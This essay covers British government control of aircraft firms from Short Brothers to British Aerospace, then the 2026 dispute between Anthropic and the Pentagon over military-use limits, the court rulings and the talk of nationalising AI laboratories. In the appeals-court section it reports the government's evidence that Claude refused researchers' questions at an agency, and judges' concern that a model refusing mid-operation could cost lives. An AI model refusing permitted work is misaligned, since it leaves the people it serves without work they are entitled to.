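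## British aircraft firms from Short Brothers to British Aerospace

In March 1943 Sir Stafford Cripps, Britain's Minister of Aircraft Production, took over all the shares in Short Brothers, which built bombers and flying boats for the Royal Air Force. Nobody accused its owners of helping the enemy, as France accused Louis Renault two years later. Over the next four decades British governments also bought the firm that had pioneered the jet engine, pressed most of the aircraft industry to merge into two large groups, nationalized both, and sold the combined company to private investors.

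### Short Brothers and the price of control

Cripps used Defence Regulation 78, a wartime rule that let a minister transfer all of a company's shares to nominees, who held them for the state. The minister needed only the Treasury's consent. Two MPs asked whether the shareholders would get their company back after the war. Cripps replied that the regulation had no provision for returning the shares (Hansard, 31 March 1943).

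Cripps had milder options. Hansard's *Messrs Short Brothers and General* records that he appointed a controller to run General Aircraft and left its shares alone. A peer quoted in Hansard's *Short Brothers* was bewildered by so drastic a step at Short Brothers, because a minister had just praised the company's aircraft. The ministry was apparently unhappy with the company's management and its slow output of Stirling bombers. The company also owed its bank what Cripps called a very considerable sum, though he said the same was true of many war contractors.

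Oswald Short, the last of the founding brothers, had resigned as chairman that January. Cripps installed a new board, and Arthur Gouge, who had run the works and designed its best-known aircraft, left for a competitor. Even after the change of ownership, workers held a meeting in June to complain about the management. According to Hansard for 3 May 1944, an MP cited the firm's rising production as a reason to nationalize the rest of the industry, but Cripps rejected the idea.

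The Treasury paid 29 shillings and 3 pence for each ordinary share and 22 shillings and 3 pence for each preference share, based on the stock market quotations of 17 March 1943. There were 20 shillings to the pound. The share figures come from Hansard for 22 April 1952.

| Shares | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, both classes | 831,302 | £1.4625 | £1,215,779 |
| Preference | 230,475 | £1.1125 | £256,403 |
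| All shares | | | £1,472,182 |

The shareholders objected that a market quotation is the price of a small parcel of shares, whereas the state had acquired the whole company. A buyer normally pays extra, called a control premium, for the power to replace the directors and decide what to do with the profits. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of other firms put the average premium in British takeovers at 34 per cent in early 1977. At that rate, Short Brothers' ordinary shareholders would have received about £413,000 more, bringing the price to roughly 39 shillings a share.

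The Court of Appeal rejected the shareholders' argument in *Short v Treasury Commissioners* (1948), holding that shareholders do not legally own part of a company's business. The House of Lords agreed. Each shareholder had to sell only his own shares, and none held enough to control the company, so the state acquired control without paying anyone for it. The Lords did not decide whether one person with a controlling block might have been entitled to more, a question that mattered to the owners whose firms were nationalised in 1977.

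In 1952 the state's nominees still held the ordinary shares in Short Brothers, which gave them 82 per cent of a successor company in Belfast. The government kept the business until 1989, when it sold it to the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier.

### Power Jets and Rolls-Royce

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, founded Power Jets with two partners and a group of investors in 1936 to develop his jet engine. By the middle of the war, the state had built the company's factory and was paying for nearly all its work. The ministry had also given Whittle's designs to larger firms that could manufacture them. Whittle thought these firms would take the profits from an invention he had made and the public had financed, so he urged Cripps to nationalize the whole jet engine field.

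Cripps nationalized only Power Jets. The company could not have survived without its only customer, so its owners had little choice but to accept his price of about £135,500 in 1944. Whittle had already surrendered his shares to the ministry. In 1948 a royal commission that rewarded inventors gave him a tax-free £100,000.

The state company soon lost the right to compete with private industry in designing and building engines. Whittle resigned from its board in January 1946, and many of his engineers followed. He had proposed public ownership himself, but within five years he had no part in making the engines he had invented.

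Rolls-Royce gained the most. In early 1943 it took over the car maker Rover's jet work and a Lancashire factory in exchange for a tank engine business, so it began with designs and plant that the government had largely paid for. Its early jet engines powered Britain's first jet fighter, the Meteor. It licensed its later Nene engine abroad, and a French-built version powered Marcel Dassault's Ouragan.

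Whittle's advice may have hurt him, because it made public ownership of Power Jets easier for Cripps to justify. But he would have had trouble competing with Rolls-Royce even if he had said nothing, because the ministry needed a manufacturer more than another research firm, and Rolls-Royce could produce engines in quantity. Rolls-Royce remained private until 1971, when the cost of a new airliner engine bankrupted it and the government nationalized its main business.

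### The mergers of 1960

By the late 1950s Britain had more aircraft makers than it had work for. A 1957 defense review had canceled most new fighters on the theory that missiles would replace them. Some companies were moving into other industries, and *British Aerospace Plc*, a company history, describes a fear that Britain might end up with no aircraft industry.

The government wanted fewer and larger firms, and it could get them without a new law because it controlled most of the orders. It gave the main military project of the time, the TSR-2 bomber, jointly to Vickers and English Electric on the understanding that they would combine. Duncan Sandys, who became Minister of Aviation in October 1959, made it clear that the large groups would also get preference for later contracts and for help with the cost of new airliners. A firm that refused to merge would have to rely on exports and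 any work the groups did not want.

Most firms agreed to combine. In 1960 Vickers, English Electric and Bristol formed the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC). Vickers and English Electric each held 40 per cent, and Bristol held 20. Hawker Siddeley bought Folland in 1959 and de Havilland and Blackburn in 1960, according to the Grace's Guide entry *Hawker Siddeley Aviation*. Westland took over the helicopter makers.

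The merged firms had mixed fortunes. De Havilland and Blackburn disappeared even as brand names in 1963. In 1965 a Labour government canceled the TSR-2, ending after about six years the contract that had brought BAC's partners together. BAC recovered through exports and other military work, and its profit before tax grew from £6.6 million in 1972 to £39.9 million in 1976. By then Vickers owned half of BAC, and the other half belonged to the General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm unrelated to the American one, which had absorbed English Electric.

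### Handley Page's refusal

Sir Frederick Handley Page had founded his company in 1909, and its Victor bomber was in service with the Royal Air Force. He discussed a sale to Hawker Siddeley, but they could not agree on a price. He died in 1962 with the company still independent.

The government did not openly punish Handley Page, but it reduced its order for Victors, and when the air force needed a transport aircraft, it chose a Hawker Siddeley design over the company's Herald. With no new military aircraft to build, Handley Page staked its future on the Jetstream, a small turboprop airliner. The Jetstream was late and too heavy, and by the usual account its development cost more than £13 million, against a planned £3 million. The US Air Force canceled an order for eleven. Handley Page went into receivership in August 1969. American backers kept a successor company going for a few months,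 but it closed in early 1970. The contract to convert Victors into tankers then went to Hawker Siddeley.

Handley Page had so little to fall back on because it had refused to merge. A steady military contract might have kept it going through the Jetstream's troubles, as other work kept BAC going after the TSR-2 was cancelled. But the refusal does not explain why the Jetstream cost four times as much as planned. Rolls-Royce, which the government favored, went bankrupt a year later because of a similar misjudgment.

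A firm could also survive outside the big groups. Scottish Aviation, which was much smaller than Handley Page, did so until 1977. It took over the Jetstream, a later version of which sold well in the 1980s. Handley Page probably needed more work than small jobs could provide, but wasn't big enough to finance an airliner alone. A merger would have saved some of its factories and jobs, though its owners would have had to accept a low price because its main bomber program was ending.

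### The valuation formula of 1977

The other firms stayed private only briefly after merging. The Labour Party promised in its February 1974 manifesto to nationalize the aircraft and shipbuilding industries, and it won power that month. Ministers argued that the public should have more control over these industries because they already depended heavily on public money and government contracts.

The bill took two years to pass. The first version ran out of time in 1975, and the second failed after the House of Lords insisted on amendments, including one that would have let arbitrators award "fair compensation" if the formula did not provide it. The government used a special procedure to pass a third version without the Lords' consent. The Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act became law on 17 March 1977 and covered 31 companies. British Aerospace, a new public corporation, received the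 four aircraft companies on 29 April: BAC, Scottish Aviation and two Hawker Siddeley subsidiaries.

The act set compensation by a formula:

compensation = base value − deductions

For a company listed on the stock exchange, the base value was the average weekly price of its shares between 1 September 1973 and 28 February 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. Most of the companies were unlisted subsidiaries, so the two sides had to estimate what their shares would have fetched if listed during those six months. Deductions from the base value covered dividends above a set limit and other payments that might have drained a company before the state took it. Owners received government stock, with interest from the day of the transfer.

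Accountants valued a profitable company mainly on its earnings. They estimated its yearly profit after tax as investors would have seen it in early 1974, then multiplied it by the price-to-earnings ratio of similar listed companies. BAC had earned £3.3 million after tax in 1972, and the government's accountants suggested a value of £31 million to £35 million, about ten times that profit. After the deductions they proposed, the owners would have received around £20 million for a company that made £53.6 million before tax in 1977.

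### What the aircraft owners received

The representative of BAC's owners argued that the formula bound only the arbitrators, so ministers were free to negotiate a price based on what BAC was worth in 1977. He put that value at £275 million, and the owners later claimed it was at least £350 million with a control premium. The Department of Industry insisted on the formula, and both sides eventually negotiated within it.

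| Date | Department's offer | Owners' figure |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 1978 | £51 million | £175 million |
| December 1978 to March 1979 | £81 million | £127 million |
| September 1979 | £85 million | £115 million |
| August 1980 | £95 million | Accepted £95 million |

The last figure was net of £19.7 million in deductions, mostly for a £15 million special dividend that the owners had already received. Vickers and GEC therefore got £47.5 million each.

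BAC's owners nearly doubled the offer by holding out. They might have got more from the arbitration tribunal, since their bankers had advised them that BAC was worth at least £140 million even under the formula. They settled for much less, which suggests that they did not fully trust this advice or that they wanted the money soon. Vickers took a separate claim over its shipyards to the tribunal, but settled during the hearing for £14.45 million, only 7 per cent above the government's earlier limit.

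Hawker Siddeley settled much sooner, for £60 million on 15 August 1978, according to Hansard for 5 July 1979. Hansard's *Nationalisation Company Assets* lists net book assets of £113.4 million for its two companies and £80.6 million for BAC. Hawker Siddeley therefore received 53 per cent of book value and BAC 118 per cent. This difference may reflect better prospects at BAC rather than its later settlement, because the formula rewarded the profits investors expected in early 1974.

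Hawker Siddeley also had less at stake, since aviation was only about a quarter of its business by 1977. The group continued to expand in engineering and bought the diesel engine maker Gardner within four months of losing its aircraft factories, according to Grace's Guide's *Hawker Siddeley*. It remained independent until the conglomerate BTR bought it in the early 1990s.

The Conservatives, who had opposed the act, returned to office in May 1979. In August 1980 they told Parliament that the terms had been "grossly unfair to some of the companies" but that they would not change them. Investors had been trading shares on the announced terms for five years, and the government had already settled with the owners of 14 of the 25 companies then under discussion, according to Hansard for 4 August 1980. However, the government raised several of its remaining offers, including the one to BAC's owners.

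### The case at Strasbourg

The owners of seven nationalized businesses, including BAC, complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that the state had paid them too little. None of them disputed its right to nationalize. Vickers and English Electric, which had cooperated with the government's merger plan in 1960, were among those now suing it. The case is named after Sir William Lithgow, a shipbuilder who owned 28 per cent of the engine maker Kincaid.

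| Business | Owners' estimate of its worth in 1977 | Compensation | Share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | £350 million | £95 million | 27 per cent |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £37.7 million | £5.3 million | 14 per cent |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £25 million | £14.45 million | 58 per cent |
| Kincaid | £18 million | £3.8 million | 21 per cent |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £16 million | £6 million | 38 per cent |
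| Brooke Marine | £5 million | £1.8 million | 36 per cent |
| Hall Russell | £3.5 million | £1.5 million | 43 per cent |

These estimates come from the owners and their advisers, and most include a control premium. The government did not answer them in detail because it considered 1977 values irrelevant. But some gaps are hard to dismiss. The owners of Vosper Thornycroft, a warship builder, received less than one year's pre-tax profit, which was £7.85 million when the state took the company.

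The first reason for the gaps was the valuation date. The companies had grown since early 1974, and the formula ignored any growth that a prudent investor could not have foreseen. The second was inflation, as retail prices rose by about 80 per cent between January 1974 and April 1977, though share prices rose much less. The third was the lack of a control premium, which the owners considered especially unfair because most of them had held controlling stakes, unlike the scattered shareholders of Short Brothers.

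The owners relied on Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. The article refers to international law, which the owners said requires a state to pay prompt, adequate and effective compensation. The European Court of Human Rights first rejected this argument, the owners' most ambitious, because it held that this part of the article protects only foreigners. It reasoned that citizens can vote for the legislature that takes their property, and that a state may have good reason to ask them to bear more of the cost. A foreign company in BAC's position could therefore have made a stronger claim.

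The court still read a right to compensation into the article, because protection of property would mean little without one. A state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but economic reform may justify paying less than the market price. How much less depends on political judgments about the whole policy. The judges thought a national parliament was better placed to make those judgments, so they would intervene only if parliament's decision was "manifestly without reasonable foundation."

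Because the test was so loose, the government only had to show that each part of the formula was defensible. An early valuation date kept the threat of nationalization from distorting the share price. A fixed formula treated every company alike and protected owners whose businesses declined. The claim for a premium failed because a compulsory purchase by the state is not a takeover bid, and because it was doubtful that anyone would have bid for such large holdings in these industries.

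Some evidence supports the argument about declining companies. Hawthorn Leslie (Engineers) had slightly negative net assets when the state took it over, but its owners still received almost £1.5 million. The protection was incomplete, because the government dropped one shipbuilder, Drypool, from the bill after it became insolvent.

The judges' doubt about finding buyers is less convincing. In 1973 and 1974 Vickers and Vosper Thornycroft had each negotiated to buy Brooke Marine for £2.5 million to £3 million, but the talks lapsed because of the prospect of nationalization. The state later paid £1.8 million. At least one of the seven businesses therefore had willing buyers during or close to the valuation period, at well above the formula's price.

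The court ruled for Britain by thirteen votes to five on the failure to allow for growth, and by seventeen to one on the other complaints about the amount of compensation. The five dissenters accepted the formula in principle but objected that disputes in Parliament had delayed the takeover by some eighteen months and that the act contained no way to adjust for this. That was the owners' best point, because a delay they had not caused made the price steadily more out of date. On 6 November 1986, Lord Harris of High Cross asked in the Lords whether the ruling set a precedent for expropriating British property (Hansard).

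### The sale of British Aerospace

By the time of the judgment, British Aerospace was private again. The Conservative government turned it into a company with shares and sold just over half of them in February 1981, at 150 pence each. It sold the rest in May 1985 at 375 pence each, but kept a golden share that let it block foreign control.

The first sale brought the government only about £43 million after costs, because some £100 million went into the company as new capital. The second brought in nearly £350 million. Together they raised about £390 million, compared with the £155 million that the owners of BAC and Hawker Siddeley had received. But retail prices roughly doubled between 1977 and 1985, and the government had paid interest on the compensation, so its real gain was much smaller than the £235 million difference.

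Investors who bought shares in 1981 and kept them did better. By the second sale, their shares were worth two and a half times as much, while retail prices had risen by about a third. The former owners had no claim to this gain, even though the ministers selling the company had called the terms on which the state bought it unfair. Repaying them would have required a new law and reduced the Treasury's return.

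GEC, which had owned half of BAC, remained a large defense contractor. In 1999 it sold its defense electronics and warship business to British Aerospace, which then became BAE Systems.

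## AI laboratories and the United States government, 2025 and 2026

Once Parliament had voted to nationalise Britain's aircraft companies, their owners could argue only about the price. The American companies that build the most advanced AI models are still privately owned, and their disputes with the US government are about what the military may do with the models and who decides whether a model is safe to release. One company, Anthropic, refused terms that the Pentagon wanted and is still in court over the consequences.

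### The contract and the two refused uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic signed without any threat of compulsion, and the government used its Claude models in classified work. By the standard applied to the earlier firms, Anthropic was an early cooperator.

The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses," according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News, Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Better models might remove the objection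 to weapons, but they would not change the objection to surveillance.

The Pentagon and Anthropic could each manage without the other. The Pentagon had three other suppliers under contract, though moving classified work to them would take months. Anthropic earned nearly all its money from other customers.

After months of talks, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic a deadline in late February 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the department had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was a necessity.

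The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept defense orders and fill them before any others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government can also use it to finance production with loans and purchase commitments, and to demand information from an industry. A company that willfully disobeys can be fined, and the people responsible can be imprisoned. A company isn't liable for damages if it has to break another contract to obey. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in the 1950s.

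The act probably could not have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that it already had the product and only wanted to use it differently. Hegseth chose the other threat, so no court had to decide the question.

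Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal determination on 3 March. Such a designation lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its contracts and its contractors' work, but Hegseth went further and told military contractors to do no business with Anthropic at all. President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon could have just ended its contract with Anthropic, as the Navy did with Hudson's ordnance plant contract in 1943.

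### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Does the law require a bad motive on the supplier's part? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought it did |
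| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, so the Washington ruling restored only some of the government's measures.

The Washington case depended partly on how to read the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation in such a list must also be malicious, and nobody had found that it was. The majority disagreed. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

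The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority accepted that a model that began refusing requests during an operation could lead to deaths. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the version for government users, after deployment. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

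That reasoning would cover almost any software supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would also be a supply chain risk. The question is fair, though the firm has an interest in a narrower rule because it advises contractors who may use Claude.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin found that it had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. The Washington majority agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the government had harmed the company, but saw no causal connection between the two, because Hegseth had acted after Anthropic refused a contract term. The refusal clearly started the dispute, but it does not so easily explain why Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric," or why he announced his decision four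 days before formally making it. The government also kept using ClaudeGov after declaring an urgent risk. The majority pointed out that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute and described the continued work as limited.

In *Youngstown* the steel companies won because Truman had no statute behind him. Hegseth had two, which made Anthropic's case harder from the start.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case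 raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still undecided at the start of December.

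### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement in February. It has since published limits that look much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement from OpenAI that its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions."

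If the contracts work as OpenAI describes them, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Differences in wording may partly explain this. A ban on surveillance that the law already forbids places no new limit on the Pentagon, while a ban that the supplier interprets and enforces could stop an operation. OpenAI's statement says companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone," which suggests that OpenAI left more of the interpretation to the government. Personal hostility probably mattered too. Hegseth and Trump had publicly accused Anthropic of endangering American lives, and signing the same terms with the company a day later would have been embarrassing.

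xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems shortly before the February deadline. Google's terms are harder to establish. It had less to defend, since in February 2025 it had removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

### Gains and losses by December 2026

The Pentagon got suppliers on terms it could accept, but it had to switch in a hurry. In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about seven months after the designation.

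The Pentagon may also have lost access to a model its other suppliers could not match. The former officials' brief points to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity skills. Other parts of the government can now buy it. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government. Organizations in a pilot program had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. They counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

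Anthropic lost very little direct revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company's prospectus, the document given to investors before a share sale, put government contracts at less than 1 per cent of annual revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have added about 0.25 per cent to sales running at $81 billion a year.

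The indirect losses are uncertain. Anthropic claimed, while suing, that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Its sales still grew quickly, from an annual rate approaching $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), to $81 billion by the end of October. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but the refusal could also have attracted customers who approved of it. Nobody has published figures that separate the two effects.

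Investors were still willing to buy shares in Anthropic. In November it sold $81.3 billion worth at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. This was the largest initial public offering on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, at $97.17, according to the Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). They later fell, then partly recovered.

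OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon, was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion that autumn, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Investors therefore valued OpenAI and Anthropic about equally. The similar valuations are weak evidence about whether refusal is profitable, since Anthropic was able to refuse partly because it was already selling so much to private customers.

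The Commerce Department did more immediate damage in June, when it imposed worldwide export restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, including Americans, to be sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Trump told Axios (2026) that in June he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat, but he signaled that relations had since improved. Axios attributes the government's treatment of the company to both security concerns and personality clashes, and it is unclear how far the restrictions grew out of the Pentagon dispute. They were still a strong form of state control, because officials decided who could buy a commercial product even though the government neither owned the company nor had placed an order.

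Anthropic kept its access to the president. Amodei had dinner with Trump around the end of September, within days of the appeals court's ruling. His influence on policy is harder to see, since Trump has largely rejected the regulation Amodei wants.

### Shares in the laboratories

Trump has suggested that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, modelled on its deal with Intel, which gave it no seat on the board. The government has spent around $30 billion in total on stakes in companies since his second term began, according to a Council on Foreign Relations figure reported in Mint.

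OpenAI itself raised the idea of a government stake in the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary. OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share AI profits with the public, perhaps through investment accounts for American households, and wanted other laboratories to give similar stakes. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the reported 5 per cent stake would be worth $70 billion, more than twice what the government has spent on all its other stakes. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks, though it has supported the broader idea of giving people capital accounts.

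A stake could also protect the company. Axios points out that a government with money in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Delaying a release might lower the value of the public's shares.

Ordinary shares would give the government little control over Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors. A 5 per cent stake would carry about 2.5 per cent of the votes if all the other shares could vote. To decide anything, the government would need special rights, like those its golden share in US Steel gives it, or would have to use its regulatory powers.

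Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking equity through a tax payable in stock. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Fortune objected to buying stakes because most of the laboratories were losing tens of billions of dollars a year, so public investment would amount to a bailout. The record share sale has weakened that argument in Anthropic's case, because the company evidently does not need the money.

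### The September accord and the November appeals

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and security measures. A company that breaks it risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. The US Navy had even less in writing from RCA in 1919, and within two years it found that the company would not share its patents or sell tubes to competitors. The accord may work better, because the government has shown, through export restrictions, that it can hurt a laboratory in other ways.

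Two months later the companies asked for binding rules. On 30 November Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation," according to an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan.

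Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluations, while the makers of small custom models could not. Most safety rules would have this effect. Congress could exempt small models, although some safety advocates consider those dangerous too. Amodei's other actions suggest that he was not motivated only by self-interest. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

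Few of the earlier firms asked for more state control than the government wanted. Frank Whittle did when he urged Britain to nationalize the whole jet engine field, but the minister nationalized only Whittle's own company. Amodei's proposals would also apply to his competitors, which makes them safer for Anthropic if Congress adopts them together. The proposals' chances improved in November, when the Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections, but there was no new law by the end of the month.

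### Predictions of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction about the government's role in his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI, which he compared to the atomic bomb program. He argued that a startup could not keep its models from Chinese spies and should not control a decisive weapon. He expected the laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, without formal nationalization, in a relationship like that of Boeing or Lockheed with the Pentagon.

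In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the government could gain control gradually, without a central project, by combining regulations, contract terms and other powers as its security concerns grew.

Events so far have followed Cheng and Katzke's prediction more closely than Aschenbrenner's. The government has restricted exports, excluded a supplier, supervised a release and discussed buying shares, while Trump has said no to nationalization. But Cheng and Katzke's prediction is easier to fulfil, because almost any new regulation could count as a step toward soft nationalization, and the dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not arrived yet. Fortune reported that in June Alex Karp, who runs the defense software firm Palantir, warned his peers that supporters of nationalization had the momentum and complained that too many people in the industry were relaxed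 about it.

Spencer Ackerman wants the AI companies nationalized, while the R Street Institute expects state ownership to bring stagnation. The record of earlier firms does not settle the disagreement. Renault flourished under state ownership, but it had to compete for customers, and a single national AI laboratory would not have to.

The wartime cases also make takeovers look more common than they are, because a state intervened in every one. Private companies developed and sold the transistor and the personal computer, both of great military value, without a state taking them over.

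### How the laboratories differ from the earlier firms

Unlike the American manufacturers that would not pay for munitions plants in 1940, the laboratories have had no trouble finding private capital. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's filing that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Private funding on this scale removes the usual reason for a government-owned plant. But thezvi also puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash. Anthropic can meet those only if its sales keep growing, and a long export ban would threaten that growth sooner than the loss of any military contract.

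Nylon sales let DuPont work on plutonium for a one-dollar fee and leave when it chose, and civilian revenue gives the AI laboratories the same freedom. The German aircraft makers lacked this freedom because they had almost no customer except the Air Ministry. Hegseth's order to contractors tried to cut Anthropic's private sales by putting pressure on its customers, many of whom also work for the military. If Lin had not blocked the order, Anthropic could have lost much more than the small share of its revenue that comes from the government.

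A trained model is easier to take than a factory because it is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. A government could therefore seize a model and leave the company intact, which was impossible with the Hanford reactors. But the copy would soon fall behind newer models if the leading laboratories are only months apart. It would also keep the behavior its makers trained into it, including any tendency to refuse requests, unless the government had people who could retrain it.

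Researchers can leave a laboratory if the state takes it over. Whittle's engineers resigned after the state took his company and stripped it of its main work, and many of the Chicago physicists refused to become DuPont employees. AI researchers have more places to go, and some already object to their employers' plans. Axios reported in November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A government that took over a laboratory to speed up its work might lose the employees it most needed. It would have a stronger hold over them if it also controlled the other laboratories, because few employers can supply the computing power that research at this level requires.

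Competition weakens the laboratories' bargaining position with the government. General Groves trusted only one contractor to build the plutonium works, whereas Hegseth already had three companies besides Anthropic under contract when the dispute began. Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to migrate to other models and perhaps lose the best one for finding software flaws. If all four companies had refused the same terms, Hegseth would have had to give way, try invoking the Defense Production Act or do without their models.
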